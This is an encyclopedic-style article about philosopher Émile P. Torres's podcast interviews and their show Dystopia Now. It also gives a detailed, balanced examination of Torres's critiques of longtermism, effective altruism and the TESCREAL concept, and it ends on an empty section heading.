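# Émile P. Torres's podcast interviews and the Dystopia Now podcast

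## Torres, the interviews and the show

Émile P. Torres (they/them) is an American philosopher and historian of ideas who studies how people have thought about human extinction over the centuries and whether causing it would be wrong. Torres is also a persistent critic of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and of a wider set of beliefs about technology that they think drives the race to build advanced AI. They used to hold these beliefs. Since 2022 they have argued against them on other people's podcasts, including several times on Paris Marx's *Tech Won't Save Us*, and since February 2025 on *Dystopia Now*, which they host with the comedian Kate Willett.

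### From longtermist to critic

Torres grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland, hearing a lot about the Rapture, the belief that God will lift believers into heaven at the end of the world. They later became an atheist but trace their interest in how the world might end to that childhood. After degrees in philosophy and neuroscience, they spent roughly the first decade of their career as a transhumanist (someone who wants people to use technology to radically change their bodies and minds), a longtermist and an effective altruist. During those years they published two books under their earlier name, Phil Torres. *The End* (2016) is about religious and secular ideas of apocalypse, and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017) is an introduction to the study of existential risk.

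Before 2017 Torres also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technology and existential risk. By Torres's account, the institute pushed them out and removed their writing from its website after they turned against its optimism about technology and argued for ideas such as a moratorium on AI development. This is only Torres's side, and it is odd in hindsight because in 2023 the institute organised the best-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

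Torres has discussed leaving longtermism at least twice on *Dystopia Now*. In a question-and-answer episode in April 2025, Willett and Torres covered the "journey out of longtermism" among other listeners' questions. In "Escaping Effective Altruism", released on 14 November 2025, they spent most of an hour on how Torres became involved, what it was like to begin turning away, and what first alarmed Torres about the movement. They also reviewed longtermism itself and referred listeners to "Against Longtermism", Torres's 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. A former member's testimony is good evidence of how a movement talks and recruits, but it carries no special weight on whether the movement's arguments are sound.

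In 2020 Torres began a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover, and in July 2023 Routledge published the book that goes with it, *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. In it, Torres argues that the rise of Christianity, with its promise of salvation, ended discussion of human extinction, and that the worry returned as belief declined. From 2023 to 2024 they were a visiting postdoctoral researcher at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio.

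Over the same period Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements, including longtermism and effective altruism, that they treat as one tradition. Torres was already explaining the term in podcast interviews in 2023, before the joint paper with Gebru came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

### The terms they use

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill is one of its originators. Introducing him in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *William MacAskill*, Fridman mentioned the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded. The centre encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Longtermism is one strand of the movement, but many effective altruists give to malaria nets and have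 no particular view about the far future.

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. The total can rise because existing people become better off or because there are more people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A catastrophe could therefore count as existential even if nobody died, as long as it permanently destroyed most of that potential.

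Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but radically changed by technology, and possibly wholly digital. Torres distinguishes AI safety from AI ethics. They use the first term for concern with catastrophe from advanced AI, and the second for concern with the harm AI already does, such as bias and exploitation. Some researchers work on both, so the labels are best read as Torres's way of dividing the field.

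### The appearances on *Tech Won't Save Us*

Marx is a technology critic and journalist whose show is sceptical of the industry. Torres first appeared on episode 116, *The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite*, on 26 May 2022, while still a doctoral candidate. The thesis of the conversation was that longtermism goes beyond long-term thinking and gives Silicon Valley billionaires a framework for ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonisation. Elon Musk was already part of the case, and one of the links Marx posted with the episode was about Musk sharing praise for a paper by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work on existential risk underlies much of longtermism.

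Episode 138, *Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch*, followed on 20 October 2022 and dealt with the effort to sell EA and longtermism to the general public. MacAskill's popular book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, had appeared that August. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by EA's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt three weeks after the episode. Torres was making the case against the movement before the scandal made such criticism common.

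In 2023 Torres contributed to Marx's series on Musk and returned that December for episode 198, on effective accelerationism (e/acc). Supporters of e/acc want AI developed as fast as possible, guided by markets rather than the state. They mock "doomers", who think AGI is likely to kill everyone if built soon. The episode broadened Torres's criticism, which now had to account for two camps that appear to be enemies. Torres has described their quarrel as a "family dispute".

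Torres next appeared in "Data Vampires", a four-part 2024 series about hyperscale data centres, the enormous ones that cloud and AI companies build. Marx interviewed Torres for part 4, "Fighting for Control", along with the *Vanity Fair* correspondent Julia Black and two academic critics of AI, Dan McQuillan and Ali Alkhatib, and also drew on pieces by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Marc Andreessen. Torres's subject, what technology executives believe about the future, was one part of an investigation into data centres and the communities near them. A preview episode in January 2025, "Do We Live in a Simulation?", returned to pure philosophy with a question that Bostrom made famous.

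The podcast directory moon.fm dates a later rerun to 24 September 2026, when Marx was replaying all of "Data Vampires" ahead of his book *Hyperscale*. His new interviews that autumn were with other people, and many were about data centres.

### Other interviews

Torres has told much the same story to a range of other hosts. The earliest long version is Dave Troy's *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022), an episode from 25 August that runs for more than an hour and a half and is meant for listeners who had never heard the word "longtermism". Two interviews from 2023 are more useful because they have published transcripts. In one, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres spoke to Nathan J. Robinson, the left-wing magazine's editor. In the other, Kelly Hayes, who hosts "Movement Memos" for Truthout, asked what activists should understand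 about longtermism and TESCREAL, and Torres told her that the bundle of ideologies "is shaping our world right now".

Torres gave more interviews in 2025. They appeared on the podcasts *Planet: Critical* and *Disintegrator*, and spoke to *Tribune*, a British socialist magazine, in July. Doug Henwood interviewed them for his radio programme "Behind the News", and *Jacobin* printed the conversation in November. On 29 December, Briahna Joy Gray, a former national press secretary for Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign, hosted Torres on *Bad Faith* (2025) to discuss Noam Chomsky and the Epstein files.

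Most of these hosts are on the political left, and several had published their own attacks on the same people. Robinson began by worrying that he and Torres agreed "for the most part" and might therefore take too much for granted. A friendly interviewer can draw out a clear explanation, as Robinson set out to do, but will rarely press the objections a well-read longtermist would raise, so readers who want to see the arguments tested have to look outside the interviews.

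### *Dystopia Now*

Willett and Torres launched Dystopia Now on 3 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump's second inauguration, with "Elon Musk Part 1". They asked what Musk was trying to do in the new administration and proposed longtermism and transhumanism as the explanation. They also suggested, half-jokingly, that he was trying to win a robot battle ten billion years from now.

Willett and Torres (2025) describe *Dystopia Now* as a comedian and an academic exploring "the philosophies and religions of Silicon Valley and tech billionaires". The tone is jokey, with episode titles such as "Mark Zuckerberg: Bunker Boy" and "The Crapture". Gil Duran, a journalist who was a guest in the second week, defended the mix of comedy and serious subjects in a post, also titled *Dystopia Now*, in his newsletter The Nerd Reich. He wrote that the material is dark and that humour is an old weapon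 against authoritarianism. Many episodes have long reading lists, mostly of journalism and prominently featuring Torres's own articles, so listeners can check much of what the hosts say.

Listeners pay for Dystopia Now through the membership site Patreon, where subscribers get extra episodes. Free episodes come out most weeks and mostly run from 40 to 80 minutes. The public feed also carries previews of the Patreon episodes, which can be very short. The preview for the third part of a 2025 series on the Zizians, a violent group that grew out of the Bay Area rationalist scene, lasts 59 seconds. Willett and Torres later made the first part of that series free during a week off. By autumn 2026 they were also splitting some interviews, with one portion free and the rest on Patreon.

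Willett and Torres had released 62 episodes in the public feed by 28 May 2026, including previews. They released three more in June, two in October and one on 12 November, bringing the total to at least 68.

In its first two months, the show focused mainly on technology billionaires and their ideas. Two episodes covered Musk, one covered Peter Thiel, one with Duran covered the "network state" (a scheme for new territories run by technology investors), and one connected EA to the "abundance" movement in the Democratic Party. Guests also discussed more practical subjects. In the first month, Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, talked about AI in policing and pricing, and in March 2025 Marx talked about climate policy and how to oppose Musk.

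Afterwards, the share of episodes on ordinary left-wing politics grew, and by spring 2026 they made up a good deal of the schedule alongside the older themes. Episodes in July 2025 covered nuclear power for AI companies and the use of technology in propaganda about Gaza. In September, Dean Preston, a San Francisco politician, discussed technology money in local elections. In March 2026, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis discussed local resistance to data centres, and later that month a secretary at the Cuban embassy talked about the US blockade. Audible's listings for May and June include the law professor Zephyr Teachout on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to set what each customer pays, and two candidates for Congress, Oliver Larkin in Florida and Austin Ahlman in Nebraska. Another episode listed for those months is about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and its joint presentation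 with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

The show still covers philosophy. Willett and Torres devoted an episode to the ethics of human extinction in March 2026 and another to AI and consciousness in May. In October they discussed "AI welfare", the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect, with Alexander Thomas, who wrote a critical book on transhumanism. It was at least his third appearance. The historian Quinn Slobodian and the journalist Jacob Silverman have each appeared twice.

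Dystopia Now has had more than thirty guests, most of them journalists, academics, comedians or activists who share the hosts' suspicion of the technology industry. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, appeared in April 2026. Marx, Robinson and Gray have been guests and have also interviewed Torres elsewhere. No guest came on to defend longtermism, transhumanism or effective altruism. Thiel, the anti-ageing entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, the pro-natalist couple Simone and Malcolm Collins, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, have each been the subject of an episode, but none of them has been a guest.

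Holly Elmore, who appeared on 12 November 2026, is the nearest thing to an exception. She directs Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI, and fear of human extinction is a large part of its case. But she came as a former effective altruist with complaints about the movement's "culty" social life, and the hosts introduced her as a "TESCREAL whistleblower". They talked about "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In the part for subscribers, the conversation turned to whether talk of human extinction is a distraction, a point on which she and many critics of the industry might disagree.

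## Longtermism as Torres explains and attacks it

### Weak and strong longtermism

Longtermism has a weak form and a strong one, and some of Torres's criticisms apply only to the strong one. The weak form treats the long-run future as "a key moral priority of our time", as MacAskill put it in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022). *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) uses almost the same definition. Because this makes the future only one priority among others, someone could accept the weak form and still give most of their donations to malaria charities. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* argues for the weak form from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and people today can make future people's lives better.

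*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defines strong longtermism as the view that the most important thing about what people do today is its effect on the far future. The paper then makes two more precise claims about the most important decisions people now face. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years after the decision. The decisions in question are how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. These claims are about which options are better, but Greaves and MacAskill also defend a version about duty, on which people ought to choose those options.

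Torres describes longtermism more broadly to listeners. They told Marx in *Data Vampires* that its ultimate goal is a "vast and glorious future", a phrase they took from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which people become posthuman, colonise the universe and create astronomical amounts of value. They told Truthout that for longtermists present problems deserve attention only insofar as solving them might influence the very far future. This second description is close to strong longtermism, but it omits the restriction to certain decisions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

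Many leading longtermists hope for the "vast and glorious future", though neither definition mentions it. Greaves and MacAskill discuss space settlement and digital minds as possible ways the number of future people could grow, then repeat their calculations without either. But the posthuman part has a basis in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", whatever its species. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out a radical change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Neither idea is apparent from MacAskill's three premises, so Torres is right to warn listeners that longtermism can involve much more than thinking ahead.

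Torres does not object to thinking ahead. They complained to Truthout that quarterly reports and election cycles make institutions short-sighted, and noted that the effects of climate change will last for about 10,000 years.

### How the argument runs

Torres starts from utilitarianism. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, a 2023 interview with Menhard, Torres explained that it favours a bigger population, other things being equal, because each new happy person adds to total happiness. Earth can hold only so many people, so a civilisation that wants the largest total has to settle other planets. Those planets also have limits, but computers built from their material could run far more minds than their surfaces could feed. The number of possible future lives then becomes so large that even a slightly better chance of reaching that future outweighs almost anything one could do for people alive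 today. Speaking to Marx in *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres said that on this view lifting 1.3 billion people out of poverty is very good in absolute terms, but "a molecule in a drop in the ocean" relative to what the future could hold.

The arithmetic works even without space travel or computers. For his most cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹⁰, or ten billion, expected lives, nearly eight times Torres's 1.3 billion. An expected number is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and in 999,999 cases out of a million the project makes no difference. Bostrom's own example is a cut a hundred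 times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point, which still saves 100 million expected lives.

This example compares two different goods, a life that would otherwise never have existed and a person's escape from poverty, and it leaves out prices. The result also depends heavily on Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, which is what Earth could support if nothing else went wrong for a billion years. If the expected number is only 10¹⁴, the lowest estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, the same project is worth 100 million lives, and the calculation favors helping the 1.3 billion poor people instead.

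Greaves and MacAskill do account for cost. Their benchmark for helping people now is distributing insecticide-treated bednets, which saves a life for roughly $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of protecting the far future, using three estimates of the number of future people.

| What $100 buys, in expected lives | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
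|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only AI safety work beats bednets, and the evidence for that row is the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard data on how much AI safety spending achieves. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. They chose both numbers to be conservative, and both may well be too low. But for anyone who dismisses space settlement and digital minds as science fiction, the case for strong longtermism rests on a guess about AI.

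Even people who accept the numbers may refuse to act on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill ask readers to choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. They call this problem "fanaticism" and consider it one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They reply partly that theories which avoid fanaticism also have strange results. They also argue that the real probabilities are not so small. On their assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety spending has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and people routinely wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the risk of dying is one in a million. This is a decent reply for governments but a much weaker one for a donor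 with $10,000, whose share of the effect is about one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill concede that things are less clear in that case.

### Digital people and the simulation argument

Digital people would be conscious minds that run on computers. They matter to the total because, as Torres says, more of them fit into a given space. They would also find it much easier to cross the distances between stars, which are very hard on living tissue. Greaves and MacAskill give the same two reasons and add that computers could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. In the estimates they use, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain 10³⁶ biological lives or 10⁴⁵ digital ones, a billion times as many. (Truthout's transcript has Torres putting the digital figure at 10⁵⁴ and then calling it a one followed by 45 zeros, so the 54 is probably a slip.)

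These huge numbers tend to dominate the calculation. Someone who gives even a 0.01% chance to biological humans filling the Milky Way has to add 10³² lives to their estimate, so their views on smaller futures make little difference. Torres doubts that digital people are possible, and suggested to Menhard that consciousness might arise only in biological tissue. Greaves and MacAskill argue that leading theories of mind allow for conscious computers and that it would be overconfident to rule them out. Even a small chance of digital minds is enough to make their estimate huge, so Torres would have to show that such minds are close to impossible. Suggesting that consciousness might need biological tissue doesn't show this.

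Digital people also appear in Bostrom's simulation argument, which Torres explained to Marx in *Data Vampires*. According to the argument, at least one of three possibilities must be true. Humanity may die out before it builds a posthuman civilisation. It may build one that hardly ever runs detailed simulations of its ancestors, perhaps because law or morality forbids them. Or it may run so many that simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else. In the third case, people inside the simulations couldn't tell that they were simulated, so Bostrom applies a principle of indifference, which says that with no other information, you should think of yourself as an average member of the whole group. Most of the group is simulated, so you probably are too. The argument doesn't settle which of the three is true, and according to Marx, Torres said that Bostrom puts the chance that we live in a simulation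 at around 20%. Musk is far more confident that we do. At the Code Conference in 2016, he reasoned that video games had gone from Pong to photorealism in 40 years and would eventually be indistinguishable from reality, and he put the odds that we live in "base reality" at one in billions. That figure gives almost no weight to the first two possibilities. The case for longtermism does not depend on the simulation argument.

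### Morality as a branch of economics

Torres told Marx that longtermists largely reduce morality to "a branch of economics". Capitalists maximise profit and utilitarians maximise value, and Torres doubts it is a coincidence that the two ways of thinking emerged at around the same time. The timing proves little, since a sound idea and a bad one can appear in the same century. Torres made a better argument to Menhard, that utilitarianism treats a person as a container for value, so that creating more containers is good because they can hold more happiness. Torres thinks this is backwards, because happiness matters only as something good for people. They side with the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who held that people are ends in themselves. They also question whether maximising is the right response to something valuable, since people can cherish or protect what they value without wanting as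 much of it as possible.

Longtermists answer that their view doesn't need utilitarianism. Greaves and MacAskill first assume it to keep the arithmetic simple, then test their argument without it. They consider "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist and so are not worse off. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may then fail. They turn to catastrophes in which an AI system, or a dictator armed with one, takes control permanently. Many people would live in that future, and improving their lives doesn't require treating them as containers. The argument still depends on counting future well-being as much as present well-being, because even a modest annual discount would defeat it.

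Torres partly concedes this. In the episode on effective accelerationism, they told Marx that someone who isn't a strict utilitarian could still think it very important to maximise value. The container objection is serious against people who want to fill the galaxy with happy minds to increase total happiness, but much weaker against people who want to improve lives that will exist anyway.

An act can also be best without being required. Most people think they may favour their own children or keep some of their money even when they could do more good otherwise. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such permissions shrink when a great deal is at stake, as they do in wartime, and that nothing has higher stakes than the far future. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, argues there are strong grounds for rejecting this principle. He also draws on the "non-identity problem", which is that decisions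 that shape the distant future also change which people are born, so it's hard to say that a bad decision wrongs any of them. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning would also undermine the case for climate policy, even though governments clearly ought to act. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and climate policy also changes who they will be.

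### The global poor

In the same episode Torres said that longtermism gives the rich an excuse to ignore the global poor and a reason to think they are better people for working on AI and space. Torres told Menhard that the view can make any disaster short of an existential one look trivial, and quoted Bostrom, who called the world wars and the great pandemics "mere ripples on the great sea of life". On Torres's reading, longtermists would consider climate change "a little hiccup" even if it killed tens of millions of people, mostly in the Global South.

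Torres grants that effective altruists have done a lot for the global poor but complains that the movement's leaders have been shifting its main focus towards longtermism. Giving What We Can, which Torres describes as the first EA organisation, began in 2009 with a focus on poverty, and many effective altruists still fund malaria nets. Torres told Marx that EA is "a broad tent" and that a number of effective altruists "think longtermism is nuts", and told Truthout that these people just want to work on poverty and factory farming.

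EA's record shows that the movement doesn't ignore the poor, but it doesn't rebut that charge against strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate choosing between becoming a development economist and becoming an AI safety researcher, and they conclude that AI safety looks better in expectation. They reach the same conclusion for a philanthropist choosing between AI safety and work on poverty. They deny that the benefits of helping people now are small in absolute terms, but they think the next dollar should usually go elsewhere, which is most of what Torres accuses them of.

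They do limit their claim to a world that spends very little on the far future. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. Torres rarely mentions this limit on the podcasts, where longtermism tends to sound like a demand for all the world's resources.

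### Extreme means

Torres's most serious charge is that longtermism could lead people to violence. They told Menhard that utopian movements have often committed atrocities, and that longtermism likewise combines a vision of a wonderful future with reasoning that lets the ends justify the means. A true believer who thought that other people stood between humanity and utopia might decide to kill ten of them, or ten million. When Torres first wrote about this in 2021, they did not claim that any longtermist was calling for violence. By 2023 they were telling Truthout that the danger had become concrete, because Yudkowsky thought it worth risking nuclear war to stop AGI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone alive, and a person with no interest in distant galaxies could want to prevent that even if doing so caused terrible harm. Still, in the reply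 Torres quotes, Yudkowsky reasoned that a few thousand survivors might be enough to reach the stars someday, which is the kind of thinking Torres has in mind.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres's case that these ideas are dangerous relies mainly on effective altruists' and longtermists' fondness for wild thought experiments. Philosophers often follow a theory to an extreme conclusion to test it, without meaning to act on the result. Bostrom himself calls his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends.

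Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good effects in the long run, and they answer no. They say that bans on acts this serious may be absolute or close to it, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Their argument about duty also applies only where nobody has to break a serious moral rule, as when a donor chooses between charities.

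So the published theory doesn't permit mass murder. But the ban is separate from the theory's calculations, and a reader who accepts those calculations and is otherwise a strict utilitarian has no reason to accept the ban. Greaves and MacAskill give an example that helps Torres's case. They write that longtermists in the Middle Ages might have tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. They present this as a problem of ignorance and reply that people can only act on their best estimates, but medieval longtermists could have given the same reply.

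## TESCREAL: seven movements treated as one

Longtermism is the L in TESCREAL, and on Torres's account it combines the ideas of the six older movements. In the December 2023 episode on effective accelerationism, Torres told Marx that the seven "historically grew out of each other" and therefore form a single tradition, with transhumanism as its backbone and longtermism as the "galaxy brain" on top. If they do form a single tradition, what Bostrom wrote to a mailing list in the 1990s is relevant to an effective altruist today. Otherwise, critics who use the acronym are blaming people for views that come from unrelated movements.

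### The seven parts

Transhumanists hope that technology will let people live indefinitely and think far better than they do now. The first organised transhumanist movement was the Extropians, founded around 1990 by Max More, born Max O'Connor. Its members were very optimistic about technology and believed in free markets, and their official reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Singularitarians look forward to the singularity, a point when technology changes so fast that nobody today can picture what comes after it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and their descendants to carry consciousness across the universe.

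Cosmism adds even bigger engineering projects, such as rearranging galaxies and altering spacetime. Gebru and Torres mean the modern version, which comes from the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, though the name goes back to a group of 19th-century Russian thinkers. They included it partly because Goertzel also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, the website Yudkowsky founded in about 2009. Its members try to reason better by studying cognitive biases, probability and decision theory. Torres thinks rationalism follows from the larger project, since anyone planning a civilisation across many galaxies will want a lot of "really smart people". The last two movements on the list are EA and longtermism.

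Gebru and Torres set out the argument formally in a 2024 *First Monday* paper. According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They conclude that the seven movements share a common ancestry, overlapping membership, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. They also argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, though they grant that many people in that race don't hold them.

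### Torture and dust specks

To show listeners what rationalists mean by rationality, Torres gave Marx an example from Yudkowsky. It compares one person being tortured for 50 years with an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck of dust in their eyes. According to Torres, Yudkowsky argued that the dust is worse, because a tiny harm multiplied by enough people becomes an enormous one, and that anyone who disagrees is letting emotion get in the way of the arithmetic.

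In the original post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (30 October 2007), Yudkowsky sets up the choice, writes that he thinks the answer is obvious, and asks what readers think, but he doesn't argue for either answer. His number of people, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents. Raising 3 to the power of 3 gives 27, raising 3 to the power of 27 gives 7,625,597,484,987, and the full tower has that many layers. The number is so large that the exact badness of torture hardly matters. *How bad is the torture option?*, a reader's comment on the post, assumes that people have ten perceptions a second and that each moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. After correcting a slip in the comment's arithmetic, these assumptions make 50 years of torture as bad as about 8 × 10¹⁵ specks, a negligible fraction of 3^^^3.

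The slogan Torres quotes, "shut up and multiply", comes from a later post, *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, in which Yudkowsky does defend the reasoning. He accepts that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one, which implies choosing the torture. He also explains why he distrusts the opposite intuition. In one study, people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of Ontario's wilderness areas than to protect one of them. In another, people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight. If people can't feel the difference between one child and eight, a strong feeling that the specks could never add up isn't much evidence.

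Torres has the conclusion right but leaves out the argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, calls this dishonest and offers a further argument. It is terrible for one person to boil in water at 200 degrees, but surely worse for 100 people to boil at 199.99 degrees, and worse again for 10,000 people at 199.98. Repeating this step eventually leads to a vast crowd in slightly uncomfortable water, which must be worse than the one person in agony. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to hold that at some point a tiny drop in intensity outweighs any number of extra victims, or that a long series of changes for the worse can leave things no worse. One reader replied that agony is a different kind of brain state, and that small discomforts never add up to it. That reply requires a sharp boundary between discomfort and agony, though plenty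 of people would rather accept the boundary than the torture. Some philosophers with no sympathy for utilitarianism agree with Yudkowsky here. The example is a real puzzle in ethics and poor evidence that rationalists are extremists.

### Shared people and shared ideas

Torres's best evidence is the personal ties between the movements' leading figures. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Anders Sandberg, later Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, came into contact and traded ideas through the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky later founded the annual Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and Bostrom and Goertzel took part. One small circle therefore produced the leading rationalist, the leading modern cosmist and the philosopher behind much of longtermism. The link to EA is weaker, because that movement began with global poverty. People who know each other also don't necessarily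 agree, as Torres's own break with these communities shows.

It is harder to show that the seven movements share ideas. Ozy Brennan's essay for Asterisk, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 June 2024, is the best-known attack on the concept, but Brennan thinks Torres has noticed something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research and Andreessen thinks that delay kills people, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and equal treatment under the law.

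Brennan complains that Torres treats these background assumptions as a creed, as if everyone who believes one idea believes the rest. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The objection is good and applies even more to rationalism, since people can use a set of techniques for avoiding mistakes without committing to a particular future.

Torres nevertheless told Marx that cosmists and longtermists want "basically the exact same" future, with a slightly different moral emphasis. That is fair to Goertzel and Bostrom, but not to a longtermist in MacAskill's weak sense who would be happy with a long, healthy human future on Earth.

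Torres makes a stronger case about what the shared vision leaves out. They said that the literature contains "virtually zero reference" to futures from the perspective of feminism, Afrofuturism, disability, Islam or Indigenous traditions, and that a small group of people, nearly all of them white men, designed the vision. *Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate does not in practice include Black and other marginalised people. A critic can accept these points without accepting that the seven movements share a single vision.

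### Eugenics

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, makes the most serious accusation on its page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. DAIR claims that the ideals behind much of the drive for AGI come from 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread among people trying to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal explains. Francis Galton started the first in the 19th century. Its supporters tried to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard TESCREAL as an example of this second wave. Transhumanism, at least, has a historical link to eugenics. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the word "transhumanism"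 to 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised it.

But ancestry is weak evidence of what people believe now. Galton also gave statistics the idea of correlation, and that doesn't discredit statistics. A state sterilising people against their will is also morally very different from a person choosing to alter their own body. Gebru and Torres need to show that the old attitudes survived, and they do have evidence of this. They cite offensive statements by leading figures, support for Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ they consider scientific racism, and a general obsession with intelligence. Bostrom sent the Extropian list a racist email about intelligence in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. One of his early papers also discussed less intelligent people having more children as a possible existential risk, though he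 didn't think it an important one.

Racist ideas were clearly present in the founding circle, and people who admire its members should know that. But this doesn't show what someone who joined EA to pay for malaria nets thinks about race.

### Religion and cults

Torres admitted to Marx that calling a view a religion is often just a cheap way to insult it, but argued that the comparison is justified here. Christianity declined sharply in the 19th century, and early in the 20th some atheists proposed transhumanism explicitly as its replacement. People would use science to make heaven on Earth instead of waiting for the afterlife. Critics have called the singularity a "techno-rapture", and Kurzweil has even set a date for it, 2045. (Marx suggested that the date keeps slipping, like Musk's predictions about self-driving cars, but Kurzweil gave 2045 in a 2005 book and again in 2024.)

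These parallels are closer than most of this kind. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces the accusation itself to 20th-century Christian arguments about the millennium. That reply is clever, but it has the same weakness as the argument from eugenics, because a criticism can be correct wherever it came from. The comparison with religion helps explain why people find these ideas so moving, but it can't show whether AGI is possible or dangerous.

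The cult accusation goes further and has less evidence behind it. Torres said that EA is "very much a cult" and that they could give 50 examples, but the example they gave was about rationalists. Someone on LessWrong had listed the great thinkers of Western history and put Yudkowsky next to Plato and Kant. Torres also described a hierarchy in which people don't question Yudkowsky for fear of looking stupid. Former members, including Elmore, have made similar complaints, and some fringe groups may well be cults. But many early commenters on the dust-speck post rejected the answer Yudkowsky thought was obvious. Torres also called EA a "broad tent" in the same episode, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a cult.

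### The family dispute

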